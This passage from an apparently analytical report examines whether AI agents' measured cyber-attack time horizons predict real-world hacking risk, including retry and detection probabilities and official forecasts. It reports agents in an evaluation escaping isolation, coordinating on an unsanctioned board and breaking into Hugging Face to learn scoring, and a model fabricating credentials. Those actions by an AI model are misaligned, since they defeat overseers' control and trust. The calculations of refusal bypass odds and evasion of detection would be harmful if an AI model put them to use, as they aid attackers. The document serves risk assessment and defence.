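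With this lag, open-weight models would reach any horizon 4 to 7 months after closed ones. The first table's July 2027 date for a 40-hour horizon would become November 2027 to February 2028 for open-weight models. At any given time, the best open-weight model's horizon would be shorter by a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time), or 1.8 to 2.8 if horizons double every 4.7 months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, which gives a factor of 2.4 to 4.4.

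Lower prices make up for some of the lag. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, an attacker could give GLM-5.2 about 1.85 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6. If the horizon grows with the token budget to the power of 0.65, as AISI's July figures imply, the extra tokens lengthen it by about 50%, making up nearly three months of the lag. This may be an overestimate, because the exponent comes from the strongest closed models, and AISI found that newer models make better use of large budgets.

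A constant lag is a reasonable assumption while the frontier moves smoothly. After a jump, the lag depends on how quickly open-weight developers can reproduce whatever caused the jump. AISI says that the measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Suppose that in April 2026 the time horizon of the best closed models jumped from 45 minutes to two hours, which is 1.4 doublings. If open-weight developers continued at the old pace of one doubling every 4.7 months, they would need another 6.6 months to catch up, and the lag would grow to between 11 and 14 months. But if the jump came mostly from more computing power or from a training method that others could copy, the lag might not grow. AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, once its weights were public.

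KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable hacking capability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so with that lag an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between March and May 2027. With a lag of 11 to 14 months, it would arrive between October 2027 and January 2028. The NCSC's forecast covers most of this range.

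Hacking capability also spreads to less skilled users. Sperisen and colleagues found that, in an earlier study, novices and technical users had great difficulty with harder CTF challenges, even with eight hours and chatbots based on the best models of August 2025. By 2026, people with no security expertise could solve all of these challenges with AI agents. Some of the change came from replacing a chatbot with an agent that runs commands itself, so a lag between models can't fully describe how quickly users gain new abilities.

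### Do official forecasts use time horizons?

In its public forecasts, the NCSC predicts events rather than time horizons. It published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses trends to 2028, in autumn 2026. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and open sources for its assessments.

The NCSC's annual review followed the same approach. According to TNW's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. It also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI hacking for geopolitical goals by then. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80 to 90%. A time horizon alone can't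 provide such a probability, because the outcome also depends on attackers' motives and organisations' defences.

The review predicts that AI will mainly improve and scale up existing tactics rather than find entirely new vulnerabilities (Burrows, 2026, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). The NCSC's chief made a similar prediction in June, saying that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). But just before the review came out, governments and companies were urgently patching two critical flaws that AI had helped to discover in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Attackers may still find known flaws easier to use, but AI can now help find new ones.

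Time horizons may influence these forecasts indirectly. AISI tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, and it works with the NCSC, which advises businesses. In May 2026 AISI wrote that the length of cyber tasks AI agents could complete had doubled on the order of "months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June the cyber agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used the same phrase to describe how quickly assumptions about risk can become outdated. They may have taken it from AISI, though the phrase is common.

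AI companies set their safety thresholds by what a model can do. Besides meeting the criterion that Zero Energy tested, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, at the lower "High" level, and both Astra models met the Critical threshold within months. AISI cautions that its horizon data can't predict when AI will reach any particular threshold. No one could have predicted when a model would reach Critical by extrapolating the horizon, because OpenAI's criteria don't correspond to any number of hours.

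## What does a long time horizon say about real attacks?

A long time horizon shows that an agent can do hard technical work on a target that someone has prepared for it. A real attack also depends on how well defended the target is, whether anyone is watching and how many times the attacker can try. AISI cautions that its hacking horizons don't show how models would do against defended, real-world systems. Incidents involving AI can't provide that evidence either, because nobody knows how long a human expert would have needed for the same attack.

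### What the timed tasks leave out

In a timed task, the tester has already chosen the target, connected the agent to it and made sure a solution exists. The table lists the main features of real attacks that these tasks leave out, and how each omission misleads a reader who treats the time horizon as a measure of danger.

| Left out of the test | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Understates the danger to weak organisations, overstates it for a particular strong one |
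| Getting in | Overstates the danger |
| Staying unnoticed | Overstates it |
| Active defenders | Overstates it |
| Targets with no guaranteed flaw | Overstates it |
| Refusals and account bans | Overstates it for models that a company hosts |
| Human help, better scaffolds, larger budgets | Understates it |

In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that "attackers go where defences are weakest". Even an agent with a short horizon is useful to an attacker who will settle for any victim, because it can search thousands of organisations for one with a weakness as simple as a ten-minute puzzle. But an attacker who needs to break into one particular bank has to get past that bank's defences.

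Getting into a real system is sometimes easy. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The omission matters much more for an organisation that has closed off such routes.

Most tests don't penalize an agent for setting off alarms. In a monitored network, the risk of being caught grows with the time the agent spends inside. If defenders have a 10% chance of catching it in each hour, it has a 43% chance of going undetected for eight hours and an 8% chance for 24. The risk depends on how long the agent runs, not how long the task would take a person. GPT-5.5 needed about ten minutes for a task that could take an expert 12 hours, and at the same detection rate it would finish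 undetected 98% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, which would give it about a 20% chance of finishing undetected.

Unlike someone solving a CTF challenge, an attacker on a real system can't be sure that a solution exists. Suppose that an agent finds a usable flaw half the time when there is one, and that 40% of real targets have one. Its success rate on real targets is then 20%. After one failed attempt, the chance that the target has a usable flaw falls from 40% to 25%, and it eventually makes sense to give up.

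Real systems do contain such flaws, though. AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in its own computing platform, and one found an attack with five independent steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Finding it cost under £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Testers also usually switch off a model's safeguards or retry when it refuses, while a criminal using a hosted model has to get past those safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten tries would succeed 59% of the time. Repeated tries are harder than this calculation assumes because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

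Tests can understate the danger of real attacks because of what they leave out. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI's testers noted that a human steering the agent, a bigger budget or a better scaffold could all improve the Zero Energy results. The testers also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### What a 50% success rate means to an attacker

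A 50% success rate is poor for a company that wants an agent to do useful work, but an attacker can ignore failed attempts because one success may be enough. At a 20% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of at least one success. Ten runs of 100 million tokens cost about $12 on the cheapest model in The Decoder's cost comparison.

Detection changes this. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try gets the attacker shut out for good. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, escapes detection and starts again from the same position. The chance P of eventual success therefore satisfies

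P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) P, which gives P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.3, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or 45%. A 30% risk of being shut out after each failure roughly halves the attacker's chances. The table shows the same calculation for an attacker who stops after ten tries.

| Success rate of one try | No risk of being shut out | 10% risk per failure | 30% risk per failure |
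|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 27% | 15% |
| 20% | 89% | 69% | 45% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 91% | 77% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 98% | 93% |

Detection matters most for an agent attempting tasks well beyond its time horizon, because it needs many tries to succeed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time rarely needs a second try.

The formula also converts a measured horizon into one for an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker has a 50% chance of eventually succeeding when the odds of success on a single try, p / (1 − p), equal d, the risk that a failure shuts the attacker out. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, those odds are the 50% horizon divided by the task length, so the attacker's 50% horizon is the measured one divided by d. An agent with a measured horizon of three hours would have an effective horizon of 10 hours if d were 30%, and 30 hours if d were 10%.

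These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, that only failures alert the defenders, and that being shut out is permanent. They also count an attack as successful even if the defenders notice an hour later and limit the damage. The first assumption is the weakest, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

An attacker can avoid much of this by spreading the tries over different organisations. Failing to find a flaw in one network has little bearing on whether the agent will find one in the next, and being shut out of one network doesn't shut the attacker out of the others. With a 20% chance at each of ten organisations, the attacker has an 89% chance of breaking into at least one, but can't choose which.

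The number of tasks a model has solved at least once therefore matters more when an attacker can retry freely, and its average success rate matters more when defenders shut out intruders quickly. Irregular reports both for its narrow tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, although its average success rate on the evasion tasks was 52%.

### Can novices now do what experts do?

Sperisen and colleagues had found that chatbots gave people no statistically significant help with hacking challenges. In 2026 they ran the same challenges with Claude Code, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people mostly helped by dealing with processes that had stopped responding.

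The RAND team concluded that unskilled novices will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. They inferred this from the simplicity of the prompts, since the second test had no new group of novices. The inference is reasonable for CTF challenges, but a novice in a real network would also have to recognise when the agent was wrong and decide what to do after getting in.

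The study shows how fast and cheaply an agent works and how little skill its user needs, but a time horizon measures none of these. An agent with a three-hour horizon could require an expert to set it up, or only someone who can install a program, and many more people could launch attacks in the second case. Sperisen and colleagues also note that CTF challenges leave out the help that AI gives defenders, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily favour the attacker.

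### What horizon do real incidents reveal?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

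That percentage is a share of the work, not a success rate. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. A program that sends several requests a second will produce most of the activity in any operation, even if the few human decisions are the hardest part. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that security critics were sceptical.

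Anthropic also reported how long Claude and the human operators worked. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operators spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the operators spent five to 20 minutes. These times don't give a time horizon, because nobody measured how long an expert would have taken without AI.

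The operation does show that attackers can run an attack lasting days with a model whose time horizon is much shorter. AISI estimated that the best models at the time had a 50% horizon of only a little over an hour. The attackers' software split the work into small tasks, kept track of progress and passed results from one session to the next, so the software and the people in charge handled part of what made the long task difficult.

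Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. In a CTF challenge, the grader rejects a false flag immediately and without penalty, so a time horizon measured on such challenges doesn't include the work of checking.

Anthropic's larger dataset covers 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the activity on these accounts with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gives each account a risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

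The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. It measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't provide a time horizon either. About 69% of attackers in the data used AI to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network.

Long horizons should matter most inside a network, where an agent has to explore and adapt. At Lyptus's rate of 5.7 months per doubling, horizons grew more than fourfold during the year that Guru and colleagues studied, yet the overall balance between early and late stages of attack hardly changed. Attackers' habits or their scaffolds seem to have limited them more than the models did, though some attackers moved towards live operations in the second half of the year.

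CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, summarises a later Anthropic report on activity up to August 2026. The report includes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and broadly concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Like the RAND study, this claim concerns who can attack rather than how long a task an agent can complete.

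In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

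This incident is closer to a test of autonomy, because no criminal directed the agents and the target was a real company. But a horizon describes one agent's success rate, and here hundreds of agents worked on the same problem and shared what they learned. Even if each agent had only a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 700 working independently would succeed 97% of the time. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, a 0.5% chance corresponds to a task about 200 times as long as the agent's 50% horizon. The break-in is therefore consistent with almost any horizon. It mainly shows that using many agents can make up for the limits of each one.

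So far, the effect of AI on the total number of attacks is hard to see. Software makers issued patches at record rates after June 2026, but officials had not observed a matching rise in exploitation by November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The head of the NCSC expected an unprecedented rise in incidents in the following months, because AI can find old, tolerated flaws at scale. Time horizons had been growing quickly for two years by then, so either the damage lags well behind the capability or other factors limit the damage.

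### How officials use the number

Kendall and Jarvis sent their letter on 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They wrote that AISI assessed model capabilities to be "doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". They did not mention that the doubling was in task length, or that the estimate applied to a particular success rate, token budget and set of narrow tasks.

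AISI's published doubling time of 4.7 months rounds to five, so the ministers may have rounded down or used a newer, unpublished estimate. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth over a year, compared with just under sixfold at 4.7 months.

A reader of the letter could easily conclude that attackers would be eight times as dangerous by the next spring. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, an adviser at the security company Huntress told business leaders that the doubling every four months should stop them in their tracks, because the pace was twice what it had been months earlier. Part of that increase came from AISI starting its newer trend line at a later date.

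Officials also described Mythos Preview differently. The ministers called it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier models. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, passed AISI's findings on to operators of essential services and called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

The ministers asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, keep software up to date, make backups and rehearse for an incident. This advice would be sensible whether horizons doubled every four months or every eight. The doubling time made the request more urgent, and an error of a month or two in it did little harm.

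In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They gave no time horizon or doubling time, and named no event that would test the forecast. CyberScoop took the statement to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would become broadly available within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no classified sources.

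On 1 December the NCSC based its assessment on a cyber range instead of a time horizon. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC's view that the Zero Energy results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It thought such attacks would probably be detectable. It advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

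That advice follows from the agents' speed more than from their time horizons. An organisation that takes a week to install a patch is exposed to an agent that can exploit the flaw in an afternoon, whether the work would take a human expert two hours or 20. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also emphasises speed, scale and efficiency, and expects attackers' goals to stay much the same.

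### Should a time horizon trigger action?

AI companies have so far tied their safeguards to what their models are able to do, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Before the release, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out the model reaching this level, and it prepared on that basis.

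The criteria for "Critical" include two things that time horizons leave out, hardened targets and targets with no guaranteed flaw. But the terms "many" systems and "hardened" targets leave room for judgement, and the company that wants to release the model makes that judgement. Such a threshold also gives little warning, since OpenAI's models went from the level below to "Critical" within months.

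Measuring time horizons can give early warning that agents are approaching a threshold. A government worried about agents with an 80% horizon of eight hours could set a trigger at two hours, which is two doublings earlier. At AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, it would then have about nine months to prepare. An independent body can run the same test on every company's models.

An eight-hour line is hard to use in a rule because the measured time horizon depends so much on the test. In July the best models were well short of eight hours at AISI's standard token cap but had passed that mark at the larger budget. A rule could require testing at the standard cap, but attackers could use more tokens. A company could also stay under the line by testing with a weak scaffold. A higher line would be beyond what the tests can measure, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours.

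Attackers can also do harm with models whose horizons are still short. The 2025 espionage campaign used models with measured horizons of about an hour, so a rule that applied only from eight hours would not have covered them. A lower threshold would have, but it would also have covered nearly every leading model since, including the ones defenders use to find and fix flaws.

The case for using a time horizon as a trigger is strongest when the action it triggers takes little time and money. If crossing a threshold requires a company to test its model against defended networks and real software, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work and a few thousand dollars in tokens. If crossing it blocks a release, a false alarm is expensive, and a horizon based on six long tasks is too uncertain to justify the block. In either case, the rule would have to specify the tasks, success rate, token budget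 and scaffold, and whether to use the central estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval. The choice of estimate could decide the outcome for a model like Mythos Preview, which solved every long task.
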